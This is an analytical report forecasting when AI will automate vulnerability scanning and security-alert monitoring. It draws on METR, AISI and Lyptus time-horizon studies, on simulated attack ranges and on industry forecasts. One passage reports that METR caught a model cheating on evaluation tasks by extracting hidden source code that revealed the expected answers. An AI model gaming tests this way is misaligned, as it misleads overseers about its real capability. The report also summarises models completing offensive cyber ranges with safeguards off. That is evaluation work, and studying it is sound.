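Suppose the best model can do three-hour tasks and we want to know when one will do 160-hour tasks, which take a person about four working weeks. The horizon has to grow 53-fold, which is 5.7 doublings. That takes about 29 months if the doubling time is 5 months and 46 months if it is 8 months.

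Over a period this long, the doubling time matters more than the starting point. If the true starting horizon were six hours instead of three, the date would move by one doubling time, or five months in the faster case. Switching from one doubling time to the other moves the date by 17 months.

We can roughly check the formula against METR's results for software. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, AISI's estimate from METR's earlier results, the formula predicts a horizon of about 37 hours five months later, in September. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

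The result is close to the projection, but the test was easy to pass. METR's 95% confidence interval for the April model ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so any result between about 19 and 126 hours would also have fitted the projection. METR also added longer tasks between the two measurements, so they aren't strictly comparable.

The formula assumes that d stays the same, but there are reasons to doubt that. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, put the growth at about ten times a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of developers' computing that they couldn't keep increasing its share as quickly. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when Faisal reported that METR's latest doubling time was still about 3.6 months. But if the argument is right, developers will reach that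 limit eventually, so it is a bigger problem for a ten-year projection than for a two-year one.

### What the cybersecurity studies found

Sean Peters, an AI safety researcher, made an early estimate for security in mid-2025. His *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* used five existing sets of tasks, which take experts from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons doubled about every 5 months. Peters described the work as a rough research note. In a later post, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he listed the first study's limitations, including that each model got only one try at each task.

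Peters's work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian not-for-profit that repeated the exercise with better human data. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the group built 291 tasks and had ten security professionals calibrate the time estimates. It tested models from GPT-2 (2019) to the leading models of early 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models had a horizon of about three hours.

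AISI uses its own tasks and a stricter standard, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and that the other lengths are expert estimates. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

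| Study | Human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peters, mid-2025 | Mostly estimates | 6 minutes at 50% success | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | About 3 hours at 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 16 minutes at 80%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
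| METR, November 2026, mainly software | Mostly timed in the earlier task set | About a working week | About 3.6 months |

The two studies found fairly similar doubling times but very different horizons. The models Lyptus tested were only about eight months newer than those in Peters's first study, yet their horizon was some 30 times longer. At Peters's own rate, those five doublings should have taken more than two years, so most of the difference must come from how the two studies measured difficulty. Peters accepted that the human times he used as reference points could largely explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

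An error of that kind affects the trend less. If a study underestimates every task's length by the same factor, every model's horizon shrinks by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling times are therefore more reliable than the horizons, and a trend from one study shouldn't be projected from a horizon measured in another.

The doubling times are uncertain because they depend on a small number of models. AISI found that its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but the estimate had nearly halved in the three months before that. In the example above, the change from 8 months to 4.7 would bring the 160-hour date forward by about 19 months. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

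### Simulated company networks

Most of these tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion links many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network and has 32 steps, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete.

Progress has been quick. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 NCSC report on a simulated attack on a company network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none had finished it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test range called The Last Ones. A later version of the model completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of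 10.

In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski give these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average progress on the 32-step network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full completions of the network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |
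| Most severe outcome on 41 browser-engine flaws | 0 of 41 | Average of 20 of 41 for the most capable |

The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so the comparison shows their maximum ability, not what customers could get from them. The browser results come from ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32% overall. These results were out of date within about two months, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

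Models with downloadable weights matter to defenders who can't send their logs or code to an outside company. AISI estimates that recent ones perform about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The length of tasks AI can do doubles around every five months, so a company that has to run its own model is about one doubling behind.

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, the simulated network behind the NCSC's December warning. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra had 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Zorz's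 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AI goes from never succeeding at a given task to always succeeding much faster than METR's curve would suggest. The curve averages over many tasks, which models learn to do at different times, so it falls gently as tasks get longer even if success on each task rises abruptly. A projection can therefore give a reasonable date for a typical 20-hour task and still be far off for the particular task a company cares about.

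Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, describes a test closer to scanning in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It gave models current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra at 63%. On the medium challenges, the rates were 15% and 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the medium ones, so human ideas of difficulty were a poor guide to what it could do.

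### What can move the estimate

The computing budget makes a large difference to the estimated horizon. AISI limits each of its separate tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. It has found that raising the limit raises the estimated horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit.

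AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that a larger token budget raised the time horizon on Lyptus's tasks from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equal to about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus estimates. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed token limit may also hide some of the growth in time horizons.

The tests also have too few long tasks. AISI has only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. When a model passes every task, its success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer, so the data can't show the task length at which it would drop to 80% or 50%.

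METR ran into the same problem despite having more tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number lasting at least eight hours, to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only five of the tasks were that long. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

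The human times used to measure task length are also uncertain. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in hacking competitions against human teams. On one cryptography puzzle, the fastest team needed 25 minutes and the median successful team 5 hours and 52 minutes. The clock started when the organisers published the puzzle, so the slower times probably include sleep and work on other puzzles. Using the median instead of the fastest time makes this task 14 times as long, which is equivalent to 19 months of progress at a five-month doubling time.

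Such errors wouldn't affect the trend if they were the same for all tasks. They probably differ, because AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks, and the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks.

Models also sometimes cheat. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR couldn't give a robust figure for the model's time horizon because the estimate depended so heavily on how it treated these attempts.

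Statistical errors seem minor by comparison. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or less than two months of progress.

The ranges also lack active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no SOC and nobody to respond to the attack. Zorz also lists several differences from a real company's network, including the absence of cloud services and real users, and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

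*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, argues that tests now need active defenders because simpler tests have become too easy for the models. Tests with active defenders cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

The lack of defenders in the test matters little for scanning, since nobody tries to stop a company from searching its own code. But it matters a great deal for monitoring, because a test without defenders can measure how well AI attacks a network, not how well it monitors one.

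### Half the time isn't good enough for a defender

A 50% success rate can be very useful for finding flaws, because a tool that can test its own findings can try again when one fails. Five independent tries at that rate would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

Real tries aren't independent, though, so repetition helps much less than the simple calculation suggests. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where METR described its results as mixed, its overall success rate would be 50% with one try. With five tries it would rise to only 66%, because the model would still fail every time on the third of tasks it couldn't do.

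Software that closes alerts has no such second chance, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether it is reliable enough. The logistic curve gives the task length for any success rate r:

length at success rate r = h × ((1 − r)/r)^(1/b)

With b equal to 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. A model that succeeded at 40-hour tasks half the time would succeed at 24-minute tasks 99% of the time. Raising reliability from 50% to 99% on tasks of the same length would take 6.6 doublings of the horizon, or 33 months at five months per doubling.

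These figures depend entirely on the shape of the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If that is right, requiring higher reliability delays the date but still allows it to be projected, though nobody has measured the current 99% horizon that such a projection would start from.

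### Monitoring has no natural length

The biggest problem with applying these studies to cybersecurity work is that their tasks resemble only one kind of it. AISI's tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target. This is similar to searching code for new flaws, although a defender's scanner can usually stop once it has shown that a flaw is real. It is much less like threat monitoring, which involves watching a network for months, deciding which of a thousand alerts matter, and noticing intruders that no alert has flagged.

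Under METR's definition of a task, much of monitoring counts as short tasks repeated many times. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. It treats searching for needles in a huge haystack the same way. By that rule, a day of triage with 1,000 alerts at five minutes each is a five-minute task repeated 1,000 times, not an 83-hour task.

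Poor reliability and limited knowledge of the organisation are what mainly hold back AI triage, and a longer horizon doesn't necessarily fix either. If task length were the main obstacle, AI would have taken over triage some time ago. Peters's models already had a six-minute horizon in mid-2025, and AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes at the stricter 80% standard. Those horizons are for attacking, so they may not apply exactly to triage. But by late 2026 the best models could do far longer tasks, and software still closed only narrow kinds of alert without a person.

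A particular weakness of the method is that it leaves out the knowledge of their own organisation that SOC analysts rely on. METR's human testers know little about the systems they work on, so that the comparison with AI is fair. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Faisal reports that in the November update no model met the standard on work that required judgement. Deciding whether an employee's midnight download is innocent requires such judgement.

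One reply to this objection is that some parts of monitoring do have a length. An investigation may take an afternoon or a week. It starts with an alert and ends with an account of what happened, and each discovery affects where the analyst looks next. Researchers could time analysts on a few hundred past incidents, run agents on the same records and estimate a horizon in the usual way.

The other reply is that progress may carry over between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, although the horizons differed greatly. Models that improve quickly at attacking networks will probably also get better at understanding attacks, so a doubling time of several months is a reasonable first guess for investigation. It is much less useful for triage and hunting, which have no horizon to double.

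### What a measure for monitoring would need

A comparable measure for monitoring could replace the length of a task with the length of time that a system can work alone. Suppose a organisation faces a real attacks per day and its software misses a share m of them. Then

average days between missed attacks = 1 / (a × m)

If a real attack occurs every ten days and the software misses 5% of them, it would miss one about every 200 days. To miss only one every five years, it would need a miss rate of about 0.55%.

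The test would also have to limit how many alerts the software could pass to people each day. Otherwise, a system that escalated everything would get a perfect score. The test would have to count the harm from wrong responses too, because a system could stop every intruder by shutting down the network.

Success rates fall quickly when a defender has to meet several conditions at once. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on 46 trials in which AI agents defended machines in a hacking contest. The success rate for patching a flaw had a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 68%. For a complete defence, which required meeting further conditions, the interval was 8% to 28%.

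Human teams would have to monitor the same stream of records, under the same limits, to show what skilled people miss. Some of these teams should know the organisation well, and the AI should have access to whatever they have written down. The trial would need to last months, long enough for the company to install new software and for the meaning of familiar alerts to change. The attackers would also have to adapt to the defence, so that the trial includes the cost Sperisen and colleagues describe.

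The hardest part is that attacks are rare. If software catches n attacks in a row, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.55% therefore takes about 550 attacks without a miss. At one attack every ten days, a single organisation would need 15 years to see that many.

A hundred similar organisations could collect that many in about eight weeks if they pooled their results, or testers could plant attacks of their own. Either way, the attacks would have to vary, because catching 50 copies of the same phishing email is close to passing one test. Testers would also need a way to find real attacks that both the software and the analysts had missed.

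Repeating the test on each new generation of models would measure how quickly the time between missed attacks doubles in monitoring. Going from 200 days to five years takes 3.2 doublings, but the task-length studies by METR, AISI and Lyptus don't measure how long each of these doublings would take.

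## What do forecasts say about the years to 2028 and to 2036?

Most of the forecasts still open in December 2026 run to 2028, and most are about attackers. The few that extend about ten years or more cover a whole occupation or all human work. No forecast gives a date for automating threat monitoring or scanning as a whole, so anyone who wants a date has to estimate it step by step.

### The UK's outlook to 2028

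In June, the NCSC said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across the UK's critical infrastructure (Computer Weekly, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, 2026). In November, it said it was highly likely that a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware would hit critical infrastructure by 2028, and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by then (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026).

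These terms have set probabilities on the official yardstick, but the events are still vague. "AI-powered malware" could mean malware written with AI's help or malware that consults a model while it runs. Criminals almost certainly use AI to help write malware already, so under the first meaning, one such attack on a hospital or water company would make the forecast true. "By 2028" could mean by the start or by the end of 2028, which leaves either 13 or 25 months.

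The NCSC also expects AI to improve existing techniques more than it helps find new vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Governments and companies had just been fixing two critical flaws that AI had found in a programming language used by 70% of websites, according to the same article. These claims are compatible because the NCSC is describing what criminals and hostile states will do, and they have little reason to look for new flaws while old methods work. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts.

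The UK's spending plans give some indication of when defenders will automate their work, which none of these judgements covers. Martin reports that the government is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents to detect and block attacks. The sums are similar, but scanning is further along. A four-week scanning pilot has already grown into searches of live government systems and found hundreds of possible flaws, while companies have yet to build most of Cyber Shield's agents.

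### What security specialists expect

Otto (2026) interviewed Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several technology companies, and Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, in March 2026 for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. Stamos expected at least two to three years of upheaval. He thought AI might be producing sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) on demand in "six months or a year", between September 2026 and March 2027.

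The early evidence favours Stamos. In July, OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown flaws during a test, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench. But "on demand" is a stricter condition, because commercial models' safeguards block many such requests.

Mandia predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". The prediction is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure an attacker's advantage. Mandia's new company, Armadin, sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

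Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, made a more detailed forecast in May. Koch, an independent researcher, divided the next three years into periods:

- **To November 2026:** more convincing phishing and faster use of newly published flaws.
- **To November 2027:** partly autonomous research on targets, help with combining exploits, and attacks on companies' own AI agents.
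- **To May 2029:** criminals sell packaged AI agents, and capable attackers use AI to research vulnerabilities.

The last item looks too late, given what agents did in July 2026. Koch's forecast table gives no probabilities, but his general argument seems sound. He doesn't expect every small criminal to become an expert, because criminals can buy tools that package the expertise. He advises companies to deal with patching and stolen passwords first, then build SOC procedures suited to AI in the last period. This advice is the closest he comes to forecasting a date for monitoring.

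### Predictions about the SOC

Market analysts have made most of the predictions about monitoring that give a date. In June, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028, organisations "effectively deploying" AI in their SOCs would cut the incidents that need human attention by 30%. The word "effectively" makes this forecast hard to disprove, because Gartner could say that any SOC without the reduction hadn't used AI effectively. The reduction is also modest, since a 43% rise in total incidents would offset it (1.43 × 0.7 ≈ 1.0).

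daily.dev's *How to Evaluate AI SOC Agents* summarises another Gartner prediction, that 70% of large SOCs will pilot AI agents by 2028 but only 15% will achieve measurable improvements without structured evaluation. The headline of Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), an article sponsored by the vendor Prophet Security, leaves out that condition and says only 15% will see results. It is also unclear what the 15% is a share of. If it is a share of the SOCs running pilots, only about one large SOC in ten would benefit (0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%).

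The market research company IDC expects 45% of organisations to run autonomous agents at scale across critical business functions by 2030, according to CSO Online's *4 ways to prepare your SOC for agentic AI* (2026). That forecast covers business in general. Crypto Nite Blog's *AI Agents in Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) also attributes to IDC a forecast that AI agents will triage 80% of alerts in most SOCs by 2028, but this is second-hand and deserves little weight. Even if IDC did make that forecast, it could come true while analysts still approve every closure.

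AI may also create new work for SOCs. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028, companies would spend half of their incident response effort on incidents involving AI applications they had built themselves. Triage systems have few past incidents of this kind to learn from.

| Who | Made | Prediction | By | Stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCSC | June 2026 | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale | 2028 | 55% to 75% |
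| NCSC | November 2026 | Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | 2028 | 80% to 90% |
| NCSC | November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | 2028 | 80% to 90% |
| Stamos | March 2026 | AI produces sophisticated exploits on demand | March 2027 | "Maybe" |
| Koch | May 2026 | Criminals sell packaged AI agents for attacks | May 2029 | None |
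| Gartner | March 2026 | Half of incident response effort concerns custom AI applications | 2028 | None |
| Gartner | June 2026 | SOCs that use AI effectively cut incidents needing a person by 30% | 2028 | None |
| Gartner | By September 2026 | 70% of large SOCs pilot AI agents | 2028 | None |
| IDC | By March 2026 | 45% of organisations run autonomous agents at scale | 2030 | None |

Only the NCSC gives probabilities that anyone could score, and its forecasts aren't about defence.

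### Where practitioners expect AI to help first

People who work in security expect AI to help with monitoring sooner than with scanning. In 2025, ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, asked 436 of them where AI would have the most positive impact in the shortest time (ISC2, 2025). It asked a similar question in a larger workforce study later that year (ISC2, 2026).

| Function | Survey of 436 professionals | Later workforce study |
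| --- | --- | --- |
| Network monitoring | 60% | 40% |
| Protecting individual machines | 56% | 28% |
| Vulnerability management | 50% | 29% |
| Modelling possible threats | 45% | 28% |
| Security testing | 43% | 30% |

The percentages are much lower in the later study, perhaps because the question or the sample differed, but network monitoring leads vulnerability management by 10 or 11 points in both.

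This is weak evidence that monitoring will be automated first. ISC2 asked where AI would help, and a tool can help an analyst a lot without taking over any decisions. Vulnerability management consists largely of deciding what to fix, which AI does less well than finding flaws. Both surveys also came before the very large AI searches of 2026, so a new survey might well give a different order.

In May 2026, ISC2 also surveyed 856 professionals who use AI. Of these, 65% said they had spent more time over the past year deciding when to trust AI recommendations, while 35% had spent less time on hands-on tasks and 32% had spent more. AI seems to have shifted work to checking its recommendations at least as much as it has eliminated work.

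Even so, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff. In *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say* (Poireault, 2026), the vendors interviewed expected AI to replace routine triage but not the junior analysts who do it. Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* reports Gartner's concern that if junior jobs do disappear, fewer people would gain the experience needed for senior ones. A shortage of senior analysts would increase the pressure to automate investigation while leaving fewer people able to check the results.

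### The US employment projection

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* projects that the number of these analysts will grow by 21% between 2025 and 2035, from 192,900 to 233,400, compared with 3% for all occupations. The job includes both monitoring networks and checking them for vulnerabilities, so the projection can't show which task will be automated first.

The growth rate is down from 28.5% in the previous projection, which forecast 52,100 extra jobs from 2024 to 2034 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The rate fell mainly because the new projection starts from a higher number of analysts. The previous figures imply about 183,000 analysts in 2024 and 235,000 in 2034, and the new projection for 2035 is almost the same as the old one for 2034. The lower rate is therefore poor evidence that the Bureau now expects AI to replace many more analysts.

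More jobs don't rule out a lot of automation. If demand for security work grows by a factor g and software takes over a share s of it, then

change in employment = g × (1 − s)

provided that people do the remaining work at the same speed as before. To have 21% more analysts after software has taken over half of the work, demand must grow by a factor of 2.42, or about 9% a year. If software took over 80%, demand would have to grow sixfold. The first is plausible for a field where the number of recorded flaws doubled in a year.

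The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the projection, which the Bureau doesn't call a forecast, shows what would happen if technology progressed about as fast as it has in the past, with cautious adjustments for AI. That assumption has usually worked well because employers are slow to change how they work. It is much less safe for an occupation whose main tools can improve several times over between two annual projections.

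### Why two AI forecasts are 69 years apart

General forecasts of AI are even harder to apply to security work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones for RAND. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

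Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap largely to deployment. A machine may be able to do a job long before employers buy it, reorganise the work and satisfy regulators. The delay between the capability date and the adoption date could easily be decades in a field such as surgery.

But it can't be the whole explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. If machines can do every task better than people, they should also be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close.

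The wording of the questions probably explains some of the rest. People asked about full automation first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, which makes the obstacles more vivid than a general question about tasks does. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same question can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, far less than 69.

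The answers are also unstable. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey one year before, and another shift of that size would bring it to 2034. The researchers answered in 2023, before most of the progress described here. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

Both questions are about when the last task or job will be automated. Alert triage could be automated 20 years before the last human job, so even a perfect answer to either question would be little help in predicting when triage will be automated.

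### How to build a ten-year forecast

A more useful method is to estimate three dates for each step of both jobs. The same thresholds apply throughout:

- **Capability:** the comparison with skilled people uses unpublished cases and the same records.
- **Adoption:** half of the organisations that do this work use AI or other software for the step.
- **Unattended:** half of those organisations let software make most of the decisions without approval.

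Each date has a range with an 80% chance of containing it, a 10% chance that the date falls earlier, and a 10% chance that it falls later. The dates don't have to fall in order. The two examples below are illustrative, and readers can replace any number they disagree with.

#### Illustration: alert triage

A reasonable estimate is that AI will become capable of sorting security alerts between 2026 and 2030. Each decision is short, and Microsoft's agent seems roughly as good as analysts at sorting reported emails. The range extends to 2030 because AI still lacks the local knowledge needed to sort other alerts.

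A projection of adoption can start from Crowley's survey, in which 36% of respondents' SOCs had AI in a defined workflow. New technology usually spreads more slowly as adoption nears 100%, so it is better to project the odds than the percentage. A share of 36% means odds of 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56, and a share of 50% means odds of 1. If the odds double every two years, the share of SOCs with AI in a defined workflow will reach 50% in about 20 months, or early 2028.

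However, the 36% covers any use of AI. If only half of those SOCs use it for triage, the starting share is 18%, and the date moves to late 2030. If the odds also double every three years instead of two, it moves to early 2033. The range is therefore 2028 to 2033.

For unattended triage, several things have to happen, so the chances multiply. By the end of 2036:

- the chance that AI is capable enough is 97%
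- the chance that half of SOCs have adopted it, if it is capable, is 95%
- the chance that half of SOCs let it close most alerts alone, if both of those have happened, is 75%

That gives 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 69%. For the end of 2030, the factors are 90%, 65% and 35%, which give about 20%. The last factor is the least certain because it depends on whether managers will accept mistakes they may never discover. If that factor were 50% for 2036 instead of 75%, the result would fall to 46%.

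#### Illustration: finding unknown flaws

AI probably became capable of automating the search for memory errors in 2025 or 2026. For flaws in business rules, this estimate assumes that an expert needs four weeks, or 160 hours, to review an application and that a tool must succeed 80% of the time. METR estimates that the best models succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about one working week. Reaching 160 hours at that success rate would take two doublings of task length, and raising the success rate to 80% would take about two more.

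METR's latest doubling time points to early 2028, and a doubling time of eight months points to mid-2029. But task length doesn't capture the main difficulty, which is that the rules may be unwritten. A range of 2027 to 2032 allows for that.

A forecast of adoption between 2027 and 2031 seems reasonable. Developers already run automatic tests whenever they change their code, and an AI search can become one of those tests. Small companies may take longer because they would have to pay for the search and deal with the findings.

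The range for unattended search is the same, because nobody needs to approve each step of a search. If there is an 85% chance that half of software makers use AI search by the end of 2030, and a 95% chance that they let it run unattended if they do, the chance of both is about 81%, compared with 20% for triage.

The difference depends heavily on where the step ends. Suppose the software also had to apply its fixes without approval, and there was a one-in-four chance that half of its users would allow this by 2030. The 81% would then fall to about 20%, the same as triage.

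#### All the steps

The table applies the same method more roughly to every step. "2036+" means that the range extends beyond 2036.

| Step | Capability | Adoption | Unattended | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Scanning** | | | | |
| Matching machines to known flaws | Passed | Passed | Passed for the scan | The software compares versions with a list |
| Finding unknown flaws | Passed for memory errors; 2027–2032 for business rules | 2027–2031 | 2027–2031 | A search needs no approval |
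| Confirming flaws | Passed where a test can trigger them; 2027–2032 for others | 2027–2032 | 2028–2035 | Maintainers disagree about what counts as a vulnerability |
| Rating flaws | 2027–2031 | 2028–2033 | 2029–2036+ | The risk depends on the network |
| Writing fixes | Passed for simple flaws; 2027–2032 for hard ones | 2027–2032 | 2030–2036+ | A bad patch can pass every test |
| Installing fixes | Passed | Passed on phones and browsers; 2027–2033 on company networks | Passed on those devices; 2029–2036+ on company networks | An update can stop important systems |
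| **Monitoring** | | | | |
| Collecting records and raising alerts | Passed for known patterns | Passed | Passed | People still maintain the rules |
| Triage | 2026–2030 | 2028–2033 | 2029–2036+ | Missed attacks are rare and hard to notice |
| Investigation | 2027–2031 | 2028–2034 | 2030–2036+ | Some of the evidence is not in any log |
| Hunting | 2027–2033 | 2029–2036 | 2031–2036+ | There is no alert to start from |
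| Response | Passed for simple actions; 2027–2032 for choosing them | 2027–2032 | 2028–2034 for reversible actions; 2032–2036+ for shutting down important systems | Delay and wrong actions can both be expensive |

The forecast ranges for capability overlap so much that they barely distinguish threat monitoring from automated scanning. The forecast dates for unattended operation differ more, but mainly for the search for unknown flaws. The later steps of scanning have ranges much like those for monitoring.

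### Faster attacks and automated outages

Faster attacks could make companies automate response before they have automated triage or investigation. Suppose p is the probability that an alert is real, L the extra loss if a person has to approve the response first, and C the cost of acting wrongly. Acting without approval is cheaper on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

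If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $50,000 and waiting during a real attack costs $100,000, software should act alone when the alert is at least 33% likely to be real. If attacks become so fast that waiting costs $1 million, the threshold falls to about 5%. Mandia says his company's agents can evade the detection software on individual machines in under an hour. If criminals get similar agents, many companies may decide to let software respond without waiting for a person.

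The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024, is the best-known example of what could go wrong. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors individual machines and blocks attacks on them. The company sent out a faulty update to its detection data, which made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand because they couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction.

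Although no AI made a wrong decision that day, software on millions of machines acted on an update that no customer had approved, because defenders wanted new detection data quickly. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself but not this kind of update.

The formula above treats each mistake as independent, and the failure showed that this assumption can be very misleading. If one AI agent protects 10,000 companies, it could make the same mistake at all of them within minutes. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 61% of respondents were very concerned about undetected errors that could spread rapidly across systems.

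Gradual release is a partial remedy. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. An agent's response to an attack is harder to roll out gradually, because the attack may be over before the first group of machines has finished testing it.

The risk of outages is an argument against automating patch installation as well as monitoring. It favours automating steps that can't break a running system, such as searching code or investigating an alert.

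### Who pays for mistakes

Liability could speed up the automation of scanning and slow the automation of monitoring. Martin reports that the UK government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. A software maker that might have to pay for a flaw has a strong reason to search for flaws before release and to keep records proving that it did.

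A SOC manager who lets software close alerts without human approval may be blamed for its mistakes. Half of ISC2's respondents said that human decision-makers are ultimately accountable when an AI recommendation turns out wrong. The manager therefore gains little personally from removing human approval, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the analysts do.

The incentive could reverse if courts or insurers came to treat a slow human response as negligent. Contracts also matter. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike failure, put its losses at $500 million and sued the company. Whether customers can recover such losses will determine whether security companies or their customers become more careful about letting security products act alone.

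### Repair and proof

The backlog of fixes could slow the adoption of scanning, since a company that can't repair the flaws it knows about gains little from finding more. It could also make monitoring more valuable, because a company can sometimes only watch a flawed server closely until a patch arrives. According to Martin, the NCSC says that even state-linked attackers often use flaws that already have a patch. Installing patches faster or monitoring better could stop those attacks, but more scanning would not.

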